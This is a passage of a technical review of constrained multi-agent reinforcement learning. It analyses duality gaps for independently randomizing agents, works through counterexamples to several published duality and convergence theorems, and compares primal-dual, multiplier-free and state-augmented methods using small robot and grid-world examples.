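Paternain and colleagues showed that for one agent the duality gap is approximately zero if the network can come close to every policy. Agents that sample independently cannot come close to every joint policy, however large their networks are. One they cannot approximate is the fair-coin policy, which plays $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ with probability 1/2 each at every step. We measure its distance to a product policy as before, by summing the absolute differences in probability over the four joint actions.

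Let $m=pq$ and $n=(1-p)(1-q)$ be the probabilities that the product policy gives to $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so

$$\sqrt m+\sqrt n\;\le\;\frac{p+q}{2}+\frac{(1-p)+(1-q)}{2}=1.$$

If neither $m$ nor $n$ exceeds 1/2, the distance is $2(1-m-n)$. It is smallest when one of the two reaches 1/2 and the other is $(1-1/\sqrt2)^2\approx0.086$. If one exceeds 1/2, the other has to be even smaller, and the distance is larger. The minimum is therefore

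$$2\sqrt2-2\approx0.83,$$

at $p=q\approx0.71$ or $p=q\approx0.29$. By comparison, always playing $(0,0)$ has a distance of 1, and so do two separate fair coins. The same argument for more agents gives a minimum distance of 0.98 for three agents and 0.9999 for five, so independent sampling becomes almost useless for imitating such a mixture as the team grows.

In the error bound by Paternain and colleagues, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.83 for these policies. With a discount factor of 1/2, the bound then allows a loss of at least 1.66 per step, which is more than the highest reward per step, 1. Their guarantee for rich parametrizations is therefore not useful for independent agents in this example.

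### The revised convergence bound

Chen and colleagues went on to ask what a primal-dual method can guarantee when the gap $\Delta$ is positive. Their version of the loop solves the team problem almost exactly at each multiplier and, after $T$ iterations, returns a policy drawn at random from those it has met. Suppose that there are $K$ thresholds and that some product policy exceeds all of them by at least $\xi$. The multipliers are capped at

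$$\Lambda=\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)\xi}+\frac{2\Delta}{\xi}.$$

If $\hat\pi$ is the returned policy and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the random draw, the theorem states that

$$V(\pi^\star)-\mathbb{E}[V(\hat\pi)]\le\frac{7K\Lambda}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{2T}},\qquad \Lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\,b_k-G_k(\hat\pi)\}\big]\le\frac{22K\Lambda}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{2T}}+2\Delta.$$

Here $\pi^\star$ is the best permitted product policy. The reward shortfall vanishes with more training, but the bound on violations never falls below $2\Delta$.

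The second inequality is wrong as printed, and the two-ward example refutes it. The largest margin available to independent robots is $\xi=3/8$, so $\Lambda=44/3$. Each threshold is missed by 1/8 in half of the iterations, which makes the left side $2\cdot\tfrac{44}{3}\cdot\tfrac1{16}\approx1.83$. As $T$ grows, the right side falls to $2\Delta=1.5$. The proof compares the algorithm's multipliers with a set of reference multipliers that has to stay fixed throughout, but then chooses a different reference for each iteration. A fixed reference gives a weaker statement, in which the scores are averaged first:

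$$\Lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big\{0,\;b_k-\mathbb{E}[G_k(\hat\pi)]\big\}\;\le\;\frac{22K\Lambda}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{2T}}+2\Delta.$$

In the example, both average scores are close to 1, so the left side is zero.

After this correction, the term $2\Delta$ is no longer necessary. At fixed multipliers, the best product policy does as well as the best joint policy, so the algorithm is also an ordinary primal-dual method for the joint problem, which has no gap. Averaged over the iterations, its constraint violations go to zero and its reward approaches the best joint value, which is 2 in the example. But to obtain that average in use, all agents must use their policies from the same randomly drawn iteration in each run, which again requires a shared coin. If the team draws one iteration and keeps it permanently, one ward never gets a bed.

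Kahe and Kebriaei (2024), in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, accept that the gap may be positive but solve the dual problem because it is easier to distribute among agents. Each agent keeps its own estimate of the shared multipliers, and the estimates converge to a common value. Kahe and Kebriaei prove that the algorithm converges to an equilibrium, then separately analyse how far that equilibrium is from satisfying the constraints and from the best solution.

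### An algorithm without multipliers

The alternative that Chen and colleagues propose also extends CRPO, the algorithm behind RRPO, and works directly on the agents' separate policies. As in CRPO, each iteration raises either a score that is below its threshold by more than a tolerance $\eta$ or, if there is none, the reward. The team checks the scores in random order, and agent $i$'s update is

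$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a_i\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\,\exp\big(\alpha\,Q_i(s,a_i)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $Q_i(s,a_i)$ is the expected discounted reward or score if agent $i$ takes $a_i$ now, averaged over what the others do. The output is a random draw from the iterations in which no score was too low.

There is no duality gap in the analysis, but a different error takes its place. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. For a joint action, the team's advantage can differ from the sum of the agents' separate advantages. The largest possible difference, over all states, joint actions and product policies, is the advantage gap, $\zeta_0$ for the reward and $\zeta_k$ for the $k$-th score. With $N$ agents, the reward shortfall is at most of order

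$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{T(1-\gamma)^5}}+\frac{\zeta_0}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

and the violation has the same form with the largest $\zeta_k$ in place of $\zeta_0$. The advantage gap is zero exactly when the team's long-run value is a sum of terms that each depend on the state and one agent's action. This may roughly hold for robots that work on separate floors, but not for robots that have to meet. To reach an accuracy of $\epsilon$ beyond these fixed errors, the method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples, compared with $\epsilon^{-5}\ln(1/\epsilon)$ for the primal-dual method.

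In the two-ward example, this guarantee is vacuous. Direct calculation gives $\zeta_0=2$ and $\zeta_1=\zeta_2=1$, so $\zeta_0/(1-\gamma)^2=8$, while the reward never exceeds 2. The theorem also requires a tolerance $\eta$ of at least 8. Scores lie between 0 and 2, so with this tolerance the algorithm would never detect a missed threshold.

Chen and colleagues therefore analyse the example separately, with a tolerance of $-6\alpha$, which makes the thresholds slightly stricter. For step sizes up to 0.001, they prove that the policy satisfies both thresholds and ends up within $14\alpha$ of $p=q=1/4$. At $\alpha=0.001$, the proof's upper bound is about 51,000 iterations, but in their simulations the policy satisfied both thresholds after 2,500.

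The proof covers only starting points fairly near the solution, where $pq$ is between 0.06 and 0.135 and neither probability is more than 1.5 times the other. Training often starts from the uniform policy, $p=q=1/2$, which is outside this range. There, both wards look equally good to each robot, so exact updates never change the policy and the reward stays at 1. In practice, estimation noise would probably push the robots away from this point.

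### The opposite example

A second example in the paper favours the primal-dual method. The team now earns 1 only for $(0,0)$, and a single safety score gives 1 whenever the robots meet in either ward. The threshold is 1.8, so they must meet at least 90% of the time. The solution is for both robots to always go to ward A. The gap is zero because this solution is deterministic, and the primal-dual method finds this solution in the first iteration.

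The algorithm without multipliers can fail completely here. If it starts with $p+q=1$, for example $p=0.8$ and $q=0.2$, the safety score is $4p(1-p)$, which is at most 1. To raise the score, the algorithm moves each robot towards the ward that the other is currently more likely to choose. The first moves towards B and the second towards A by equal amounts, so $p+q$ stays at 1 and the score never reaches the threshold.

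Other starting points can also lead to poor results. In a further calculation, both robots start with the same probability, below 1/2, of going to ward A. Both move towards ward B to raise the safety score, until they meet often enough. The algorithm then moves them back towards A to raise the reward, but the safety score soon falls below the threshold again. The policy stays near $p=q\approx0.053$, where the reward is about 0.006 out of a possible 2. To reach the solution, the robots would have to cross a region in which they often miss each other. These examples support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that neither algorithm is always better.

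### The grid world

The paper's last experiment has two agents on a four-by-four grid. They start in the same corner and have to reach a target two squares below it. Each agent receives a reward of $-1$ for each step, $-5$ for walking into the edge, and 0 once it has arrived at the target, where it stays. The safety score is $-1$ whenever the agents share a square other than the target. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a threshold of $-1$, they may share only the starting square. In the best plan, which is deterministic, one agent takes the direct route of two steps and the other goes around in four. Their average discounted reward is $-2.6695$, and the gap is zero.

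Chen and colleagues compared their two algorithms with an earlier actor-critic method called CNAC, which makes one small policy change per multiplier update. They used exact values instead of estimates and ran each method for 100 iterations. All three met the threshold within 10 iterations. The primal-dual method reached the best reward within 3 iterations, and the algorithm without multipliers did so within 70. CNAC settled at about $-4.5$.

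The duality gap is also zero when the threshold is relaxed to $-1.1$, although the paper reports a positive gap there. All three methods began to violate the constraint occasionally at this threshold, which the paper attributes to the gap. If both agents take the direct route, they share one more square, the reward rises to $-1.9$, and the safety score falls to $-1.9$. The best joint policy does this with probability 1/9 and otherwise uses the two separate routes, for a reward of $-2.584$. One agent takes the direct route in both cases, so only the other has to randomize. The best joint policy is therefore a product policy, and independent agents can achieve the full dual value.

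The violations have a simpler explanation, at least for the primal-dual method. It chooses a deterministic plan at each iteration, so it can't use the required mixture within an iteration. When both agents take the direct route, the score is 0.8 below the threshold, and the multiplier rises by 0.8. When they separate, the score is 0.1 above the threshold, and the multiplier falls by 0.1. For the rises and falls to balance, the method has to break the constraint in about one iteration out of nine, even though strong duality holds.

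## Multi-agent settings in which strong duality is proved, refuted or assumed

Papers on constrained multi-agent learning disagree about strong duality, mostly because they differ in which joint policies they allow. If a central controller picks the joint action, or if all agents can act on a shared random signal, the team is a single decision-maker and the single-agent zero-gap theorem applies unchanged. If the agents randomize independently, strong duality needs a separate proof. Some papers give a flawed one, and others cite the single-agent theorem as if it applied.

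### Agents that share only a budget

Independence costs nothing if the agents affect each other only through a common budget. Suppose that each agent $i$ has a local state $s_i$, which depends only on its own past states and actions, and that the reward and every cost are sums with one term per agent:

$$p(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_i p_i(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i),\qquad r(s,a)=\sum_i r_i(s_i,a_i),\qquad c(s,a)=\sum_i c_i(s_i,a_i).$$

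Ten robots on ten floors sharing one electricity budget fit this description. The following proof that such a team has no duality gap uses only the flow equations and does not come from the papers discussed here.

Take any joint policy, even one that correlates the robots' actions and uses all their states. Let $\rho_i(s_i,a_i)$ be the discounted share of time that robot $i$ spends in local state $s_i$ taking action $a_i$. If we sum the team's flow equations over the other robots' states, their transition probabilities add up to 1 and disappear. This leaves

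$$\sum_{a_i}\rho_i(s_i',a_i)=(1-\gamma)\mu_i(s_i')+\gamma\sum_{s_i,a_i}p_i(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\,\rho_i(s_i,a_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the distribution of robot $i$'s starting state. These are the flow equations of an ordinary MDP for robot $i$ alone, so some local policy $\pi_i(a_i\mid s_i)$ has exactly the occupancy measure $\rho_i$. If every robot uses its local policy, the team's reward and costs are the same as before, because both are sums over robots. Some optimal joint policy is therefore a product policy, and the gap is zero. The robots don't even need to see each other's states.

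The additive form excludes many safety costs. Suppose two robots may together draw an average of one unit of power per step. They can toss a shared coin to decide which of them draws a unit, or each can toss its own coin to decide whether to draw one. Both methods use one unit on average, but with separate coins both robots draw power at once a quarter of the time. If simultaneous use trips the fuse, the cost depends on the combination of the robots' actions, and the proof no longer applies. The same is true of the cost of a collision between two robots.

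A cost of this kind doesn't always create a duality gap. If each unit drawn earns 1 and both robots may draw at once in at most a quarter of the steps, the best joint policy earns 1.25 per step. Independent robots can match this if one always draws and the other draws a quarter of the time.

### Constrained Markov potential games

Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, studied agents that may have different rewards but whose incentives fit a single function. In a Markov potential game, there is a potential $\Phi$ such that, whenever agent $i$ changes its policy from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$ and the others keep theirs,

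$$V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=\Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-\Phi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}).$$

Here $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected reward. In a cooperative team, $\Phi$ is the team's reward. Some traffic problems also have a potential, although each driver cares only about their own journey.

The constrained version limits expected costs, which may depend on every agent's actions. A policy that maximizes $\Phi$ within these limits is a Nash equilibrium, because any permitted change that benefited the agent making it would raise $\Phi$ by the same amount, which is impossible at the maximum.

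With a multiplier $\lambda$, subtracting $\lambda c$ from every agent's reward gives another potential game, this one without cost limits, for which good algorithms exist. But the duality gap can be positive because each agent's policy gives probabilities only to its own actions. Alatur and colleagues found a cooperative example with one state, one step, two agents who each choose action 1 or 2, and a limit of 1/2 on expected cost.

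| Joint action | Reward | Cost | Lagrangian at $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 3 | 0 | 3.5 |
| $(1,2)$ or $(2,1)$ | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| $(2,2)$ | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |

Let $p$ and $q$ be the agents' probabilities of choosing action 2. The expected reward is $3-p-q+3pq$ and the expected cost is $pq$. For a given cost, the reward is highest when $p=q$, where it equals $3-2p+3p^2$. This function is convex, so its maximum over the permitted range $0\le p\le\sqrt{1/2}$ is at an endpoint. It equals 3 at $p=0$ and $4.5-\sqrt2\approx3.09$ at $p=\sqrt{1/2}$. (The paper later gives the best permitted value as 3, apparently by mistake.) The dual function is $\max\{3+\lambda/2,\;4-\lambda/2\}$, with a minimum of 3.5 at $\lambda=1$. The duality gap is therefore $\sqrt2-1$, or about 0.41.

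Both $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ maximize the Lagrangian at $\lambda=1$, so an algorithm that solves the dual problem may return $(2,2)$, whose cost is twice the limit. Alatur and colleagues conclude that dual methods can be unsafe as well as suboptimal. Their example has a duality gap, but the gap doesn't cause this danger, since the same tie would arise with a central controller, for which the gap is zero.

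Their alternative, CA-CMPG, is a form of coordinate ascent, in which one agent changes its policy at a time. It starts from a policy that satisfies the constraints. In each round, every agent computes an approximately best permitted reply to the others' current policies, which is a single-agent CMDP because those policies are held fixed. If the largest improvement exceeds $\varepsilon/2$, the agent with that improvement switches to its new policy. Otherwise the algorithm stops at an $\varepsilon$-Nash policy, where no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by a permitted change.

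Each switch raises the potential $\Phi$ by more than $\varepsilon/2$. With $n$ agents, $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, $\Phi$ can vary by at most $nH$, since $n$ single-agent changes lead from any joint policy to any other and each changes $\Phi$ by at most $H$. So there are fewer than $2nH/\varepsilon$ switches.

When the agents don't know the game, they have to estimate their replies from samples. If they have a simulator that can sample the next state from any state and joint action, the number of samples grows as $H^8/(\varepsilon^3\zeta^2)$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\zeta$ is the margin in Slater's condition. If they have no such simulator and must respect the limits during exploration too, it grows as $H^{10}/(\varepsilon^5c^2)$, where $c$ is a positive constant no larger than $\zeta$. This safe version needs additional assumptions.

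A Nash policy may earn less reward than the best policy for the team. In the game above, coordinate ascent that starts at $(1,1)$ stops there, with a reward of 3. In the two-ward example, it can also stop at the uniform policy, with a reward of 1 instead of 1.25. The method avoids the duality gap because it never solves the dual problem, but it does not search for the team's optimum.

### A disputed theorem for shared constraints

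In *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (AAAI 2025), Feng, Dorothy and Fu returned to the primal-dual approach. They knew of the earlier counterexample but claimed that strong duality holds under a stronger form of Slater's condition, which requires that each agent can bring the shared cost below its limit by a fixed margin $u$ on its own, whatever the other agents do.

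This condition is demanding. For example, with three robots and a limit on total collisions, robot 3 can't stop robots 1 and 2 from running into each other. Feng and colleagues suggest checking the condition by solving one zero-sum game per agent, in which that agent tries to lower the cost and all the others try to raise it. The condition holds for that agent if it can keep the cost below the limit whatever the others do.

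Alatur and colleagues' game satisfies this condition with $u=1/2$, because either agent can choose action 1, which makes the cost zero whatever the other does, but the gap is still $\sqrt2-1$. Repeating the game with a discount factor $\gamma$ and fixed action probabilities, as in Feng and colleagues' formulation, only multiplies the gap by $1/(1-\gamma)$. Their theorem is therefore false for the product policies they use.

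The error in Feng and colleagues' proof is in the convexity step. They write the Lagrangian as a linear function of the probabilities of whole sequences of states and actions, then apply a minimax theorem that requires the set of attainable probabilities to be convex. They state without proof that it is, but for product policies it isn't, as explained earlier. Slater's condition, however strong, doesn't make this set convex.

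The algorithm alternates between finding an approximate equilibrium at the current multiplier and updating the multiplier. It then returns one of the policies it found, drawn at random either uniformly or with more weight on later policies. Every policy it can return is a product policy.

The same game is also a counterexample to the published bound, under which the expected violation of the returned policy vanishes with more training, apart from an error due to inexact equilibria. Suppose the algorithm always finds the exact equilibrium with the highest potential, which its rules allow. When the multiplier is below 1, it chooses $(2,2)$, which exceeds the limit by 0.5 per step, and when the multiplier is above 1, it chooses $(1,1)$, which is 0.5 below the limit. The multiplier therefore ends up oscillating around 1, and about half of the policies exceed the limit. If the policies are weighted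 equally, the expected violation approaches 0.25 per step.

This second error comes from a changing reference multiplier, the same mistake as in the bound by Chen and colleagues. It does not come from the false duality theorem, because the convergence proof uses duality only for one agent's best reply to fixed policies of the others, where the single-agent theorem applies.

### Correlated equilibria and zero-sum games

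Feng and colleagues adapted their duality proof from work by Chen, Ma and Zhou on correlated equilibria in constrained Markov games. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action and tells each agent only its own action, and no agent gains by deviating. Because the mediator can correlate the agents' actions, the set of attainable sequence probabilities is convex, so the proof step that fails for Nash equilibria works here.

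In the two-action game, a mediator could recommend $(1,1)$ or $(2,2)$ with equal probability. Each agent knows that the other has received the same recommendation, so switching would lower its reward from 4 to 2 after "2" and from 3 to 2 after "1". The agents therefore follow the recommendations and receive an average reward of 3.5, with an expected cost of exactly 1/2. They need the mediator, or another shared signal, every time they play.

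In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to coordinate. If the game has a single step and each player has limits only on its own action probabilities, such as a cap on how often it may take a risky action, then each player's permitted set is convex and the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. The game therefore has a value by von Neumann's minimax theorem, and each player's best reply solves a linear program with no duality gap. This argument fails when there is a limit on a cost that depends on both players' actions, because what one player may do then depends on what the other does.

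Feng and colleagues cite a learning algorithm by Ding and colleagues for constrained zero-sum games with many states. The algorithm has a bound on regret, the total shortfall during learning compared with a fixed standard. Neither this bound nor the minimax theorem applies to a cooperative team, whose members would gain from coordination.

### Teams with a partial view

In *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, Khan and Subramanian (2023) claim that the duality gap is zero for teams whose members see different things, even without Slater's condition. Each agent receives both shared and private observations and may use its whole history of both. They assume that the agents choose from finitely many actions, that the observations come from a countable set, and that the constraint costs are bounded.

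The paper specifies policies in which each agent randomizes independently of the others at every step, with no common randomness. The proof also lets each agent draw a complete policy at random before the run, again independently. This adds nothing, since Khan and Subramanian show that an agent can reproduce any such draw by randomizing at each step.

The minimax theorem in the next step requires a way to average two policies. The average must stay in the policy set, and, when maximizing reward, its Lagrangian must be at least the average of the two policies' Lagrangians. (Khan and Subramanian minimize a cost, which reverses the inequality.) The two natural ways to average "always $(1,1)$" and "always $(2,2)$" each fail one of these conditions.

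Averaging the joint distributions gives each of the two joint actions a probability of one half. The Lagrangian of this average is the average of the original two, but the agents' actions are now correlated, so the policy is outside the set. Averaging each agent's own distribution keeps the policy in the set, but each agent then randomizes independently. In Alatur and colleagues' game, the reward becomes 2.75 and the cost 0.25, so the Lagrangian at $\lambda=1$ is 3, below the average of 3.5. The proof uses both convexity of the set, which holds only for the second kind of averaging, and linearity of the Lagrangian, which holds only for the first.

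The theorem itself is also false. In one counterexample, a team plays the two-action game once, without useful observations, and then moves to a state where all rewards and costs are zero forever. This satisfies every assumption, including Slater's condition, which holds because $(1,1)$ has no cost. Only the first action matters, so the agents can't use their histories to take turns. The best permitted reward is about 3.09 and the dual value is 3.5, as before.

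A modified version looks sound if the team may draw all its policies together from any joint distribution, because the first kind of averaging then gives another joint distribution. Khan and Subramanian already show that this larger set of distributions is compact and that the Lagrangian has the necessary continuity on it, so the minimax step should hold. That would prove strong duality for partially observed teams with shared randomness. Shared observations sometimes already provide this randomness, for instance if both agents see the same fair coin flip before they act.

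The longer companion paper, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023), contains the same proof and builds a learning method on it. The method uses a fictitious coordinator that sees only the shared observations and gives each agent a rule for turning its private history into action probabilities. Such a coordinator would normally be a single decision-maker, but Khan and Subramanian do not let it choose the rules at random, so that separate agents can carry out its plan without a shared signal. This restriction removes the randomness that would have made the duality theorem true.

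Some of the companion paper doesn't depend on the theorem. For a fixed multiplier, the coordinator still faces an unconstrained problem, which dynamic programming can solve in principle. Khan and Subramanian's plan to compress long histories into shorter summaries that work for every multiplier is also still useful. But it no longer follows that finding the best multiplier solves the constrained problem for agents without shared randomness.

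### Citing the single-agent theorem for a team

In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) state that strong duality holds under Slater's condition. They cite the 2019 theorem by Paternain and colleagues, whereas Khan and Subramanian tried to prove duality for their own policy set. The 2026 paper restricts the team to policies of the form $\prod_i\pi_i(a_i\mid s_i)$, in which each agent acts on its own local state. The cited theorem lets a single agent choose any randomized policy, so it doesn't justify the claim.

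Their other assumptions don't rule out a duality gap. They require each agent's state to change independently of the others and every reward and cost to be a sum of terms for pairs of agents. The proof for teams that share only a budget also makes the first assumption, but pair terms are more general than the single-agent terms it uses. With two agents, a single pair term can represent any reward or cost function. Alatur and colleagues' game therefore satisfies all the assumptions and still has a gap.

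Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also list four sources of error in the values that their algorithm learns: splitting the problem into pairs, imperfect coordination of actions, limited data, and the neural network. In the two-agent game with exact values, all four errors are zero. The duality gap is a separate error, so a designer who eliminated all four could still lose reward or break the limit.

By their convergence theorem, the average multiplier approaches a solution of the dual problem. They infer that the resulting policy is optimal for the constrained problem, but that doesn't follow here because the greedy joint actions at the dual solution $\lambda=1$ are $(1,1)$, which earns 3 rather than 3.09, and $(2,2)$, which breaks the limit.

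Problems with several steps create a further mismatch. The algorithm learns one function for future reward and another for future cost, then combines them with the multiplier when it picks an action. It estimates both on the assumption that the agents will later act to maximize the reward alone. This avoids retraining for each multiplier, but the combined score is not the true Lagrangian value. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't strictly cover the policy the agents carry out.

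The practical method is nevertheless closer to the single-agent setting than its problem statement suggests. Before each action, the agents exchange messages to agree on a joint action that scores well across all pairs. Their actions are therefore not independent, and the agents could also agree on a shared random draw. If Amaya-Corredor and colleagues defined the problem over joint policies and let the agents use such a draw, they could legitimately cite the single-agent theorem. During training, the method already adds random noise to the action scores before the agents exchange messages, so that all agents respond to the same noise.

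Their main experiments don't rely on strong duality. They train one model, run it with a range of multipliers, and measure how well the agents cover their targets and how often they overlap. A designer can then pick a multiplier whose measured overlap is acceptable, whether or not there is a duality gap. The method can miss useful policies, though. In the two-action game, multipliers below 1 give $(2,2)$ and those above 1 give $(1,1)$, so no multiplier produces the policy that earns 3.09 within the limit. The experiments also set the collision limit to zero during training. No policy can have fewer than zero collisions, so they violate Slater's condition, which the paper assumes.

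Kahe and Kebriaei are more careful and allow for a positive gap. They define the parameterized duality gap as the difference between the best value over all product policies and the Lagrangian value at the policy and multipliers where their distributed algorithm settles. Besides any duality gap in the problem itself, this difference reflects the limits of the networks and the possibility that learning finds only a local optimum. Paternain and colleagues could bound the corresponding error for a rich network because their unrestricted problem had no duality gap, but Kahe and Kebriaei can't rely on a zero gap in theirs.

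They also prove that the constraints hold if the multipliers settle strictly inside their allowed range. (Their statement of Slater's condition reverses the inequality, which seems to be a misprint.) The convergence argument assumes that learning stops at a single policy for each set of multipliers, and that this policy changes continuously with the multipliers. The two-action game violates this assumption. For any multiplier between 0 and 2, neither agent gains by switching actions on its own at $(1,1)$ or $(2,2)$, so gradient learning can stop near either one.

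The gradient of the Lagrangian also vanishes at the best permitted product policy, $p=q=\sqrt{1/2}$, but only when $\lambda=3-\sqrt2\approx1.59$, not at the dual solution of 1. Even with that multiplier, the policy is a saddle point. The Lagrangian increases if both agents slightly raise their probability of action 2, or if both slightly lower it. Ordinary gradient steps would therefore move away from this policy even if $\lambda$ were fixed at 
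$3-\sqrt2$.

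## Why the optimal multiplier does not by itself yield a safe policy

Even with a single agent and no duality gap, a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier may violate the constraints, so knowing the multiplier is not enough to find a safe policy.

In the example with the risky and the safe action, every mixture of the two maximizes the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier of 1. This includes always taking the risky action, which has a cost four times the limit of 0.25, and always taking the safe action, which earns no reward.

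*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves that, without a duality gap, the optimal policies are always among the maximizers of the Lagrangian at $\lambda^\star$. An optimal policy $\pi^\star$ satisfies the constraints, so $L(\pi^\star,\lambda^\star)\ge V(\pi^\star)=P^\star$, and without a gap $P^\star$ is the largest value the Lagrangian can take at $\lambda^\star$. But maximizing the Lagrangian at a fixed multiplier is an unconstrained MDP, which always has a deterministic maximizer. If the constrained problem can only be solved by randomizing, that deterministic policy does not solve it. With a duality gap, the optimal policy may not be a maximizer, as with the two robots whose best independent policy was $p=q=1/4$.

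### The multiplier settles but the policy does not

Suppose a primal-dual method finds an exactly optimal policy for each multiplier, starting from a multiplier of 0 with a step size of 0.1. When the multiplier is below 1, the agent takes the risky action and the multiplier rises by $0.1\times0.75=0.075$. When it is above 1, the agent takes the safe action and the multiplier falls by 0.025. The multiplier reaches 1.05 after 14 risky iterations, and the method soon settles into a repeating cycle of one risky iteration and three safe ones.

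| Iterations so far | Share of risky iterations |
|---|---|
| 14 | 100% |
| 100 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 25.1% |

The average approaches the limit because the multiplier keeps a running account of the excess cost. Each update adds $\eta\,(C(\pi_t)-d)$, and cutting off negative values can only make the multiplier larger. After $T$ updates from zero,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(C(\pi_t)-d\big)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_T}{\eta T}.$$

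The average excess therefore vanishes if the multiplier stays bounded. Yet no single iterate solves the problem, since each has a cost of either 1 or 0. A step size of 0.01 keeps the multiplier closer to 1, but the policy still jumps between the extremes, and training begins with 134 risky iterations instead of 14.

### Averages, random draws and last iterates

Some convergence theorems bound only the average cost over all iterations, so unused budget in one iteration can offset violations in another, as it does here.

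Other theorems concern a policy drawn at random from those produced during training. If the designer draws again before every run, the expected cost is the training average, and the limit holds in the long run. If the designer draws once and installs the result, there is a one-in-four chance that the installed agent always takes the risky action. The expected cost of the draw is 0.25, which equals the limit, but the expected violation, $\mathbb{E}[\max\{0,C-d\}]$, is $0.25\times0.75\approx0.19$. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, consider such mixtures dangerous for this reason, and impractical because the designer has to store every policy.

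A last-iterate guarantee ensures that the policy held when training stops is itself nearly optimal and nearly within the limits. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the right goal because a deployed robot runs one policy, not an average of its training history. That seems correct for any system that installs a fixed policy. Drawing a policy at random from the training iterations can be enough for a fleet that redraws before every run and whose costs can be averaged, although all members of a team would have to draw the same iteration.

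Some multi-agent results are weaker than all of these. The proof in *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* bounds a weighted average of squared errors over training. It follows that at least one iteration has a squared error within that bound, but it need not be the last iteration.

### Letting the multiplier move during use

State-augmented constrained reinforcement learning makes the switching part of the deployed system. During training, the algorithm samples states together with multipliers and learns a policy $\pi(a\mid s,\lambda)$ that maximizes the Lagrangian at every multiplier. Once deployed, the agent follows this policy for an epoch of $T_0$ steps, measures its costs or scores, updates the multiplier, and repeats the process with the new value.

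The theorem behind the method assumes that some policy satisfies the constraints strictly, that scores are bounded, and that each epoch gives an unbiased estimate of the long-run scores. Under these assumptions, the averages over a single infinite run meet the constraints with probability 1, and the expected average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best, where $B$ bounds how far a constraint score can be from its threshold in one step. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any individual policy used during the run is nearly optimal.

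The paper illustrates this with a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and otherwise as much time as possible at $R_0$. From $R_0$ it has to move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to $R_0$. Choosing between the two moves with a fair coin is optimal, and the robot then spends a third of its time in each place. But this policy is not the unique maximizer of the Lagrangian for any pair of multipliers. If both multipliers are below 1, the robot maximizes the Lagrangian by returning to $R_0$ whenever it can. If one is above 1 and higher than the other, it does so by staying in the corresponding region forever. If both equal 1, every policy has the same Lagrangian value.

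In a simulation of 1,000 epochs with ten steps each, the robot switched between always leaving $R_1$ and always staying there, and on average it spent a third of its time in $R_1$. An ordinary primal-dual method, run for 400,000 epochs, also switched, but it needed about 8,000 epochs to relearn its behaviour after a multiplier crossed 1, and the shortfall grew in the meantime. In a second experiment, an agent on a 10-by-10 square had to watch four regions for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

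This method suits patrol constraints better than collision constraints. The multiplier rises only after the agent measures a violation, so the agent has to incur the harm before it becomes more careful. The published procedure also starts every deployment with multipliers of zero. In the example with the risky action and a step size of 0.1, the agent therefore begins with 14 risky epochs in a row. Starting near the optimal multiplier would avoid this.

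### Averaging the policies into one

The same paper mentions averaging the policies met along the way as an alternative, but the result depends on what is averaged. In the monitoring problem, the switching robot spends about two thirds of its epochs returning to $R_0$ whenever possible and a sixth staying in each region. If a robot averages the action probabilities of these policies, it stays in $R_1$ with probability 1/6 at each step. It then spends 3/11 of its time in each region, about 27%, and misses both requirements. Averaging the occupancy measures instead gives equal shares to staying in $R_1$ and leaving it, which recovers the fair coin exactly.

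*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses this second kind of average. Its algorithm updates occupancy measures directly, with optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost, and returns the single policy that corresponds to the average measure. After $T$ episodes, that policy's shortfall on the combined objective is of order $1/\sqrt T$. With high probability, every policy executed during learning, not just the average, keeps its expected cost within the limit. This guarantee requires a known policy that stays strictly within the limits. If the learner doesn't know that policy's costs, it can estimate them conservatively and keep the guarantee. If it doesn't know such a policy, the total violation during learning is bounded by a constant.

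The method is for a single decision-maker with finitely many states and actions. Independent agents generally can't use it, because the averaged policy may require them to correlate their actions.

### Whether a shared multiplier coordinates a team

Robots that see the same changing multiplier don't need an averaged policy, because each can follow its part of the best deterministic joint policy for the multiplier's current value. In the two-ward example, the cycle that made the primal-dual method fail then becomes a solution. The robots switch wards together after each run, so they always meet and earn the full dual value of 2.

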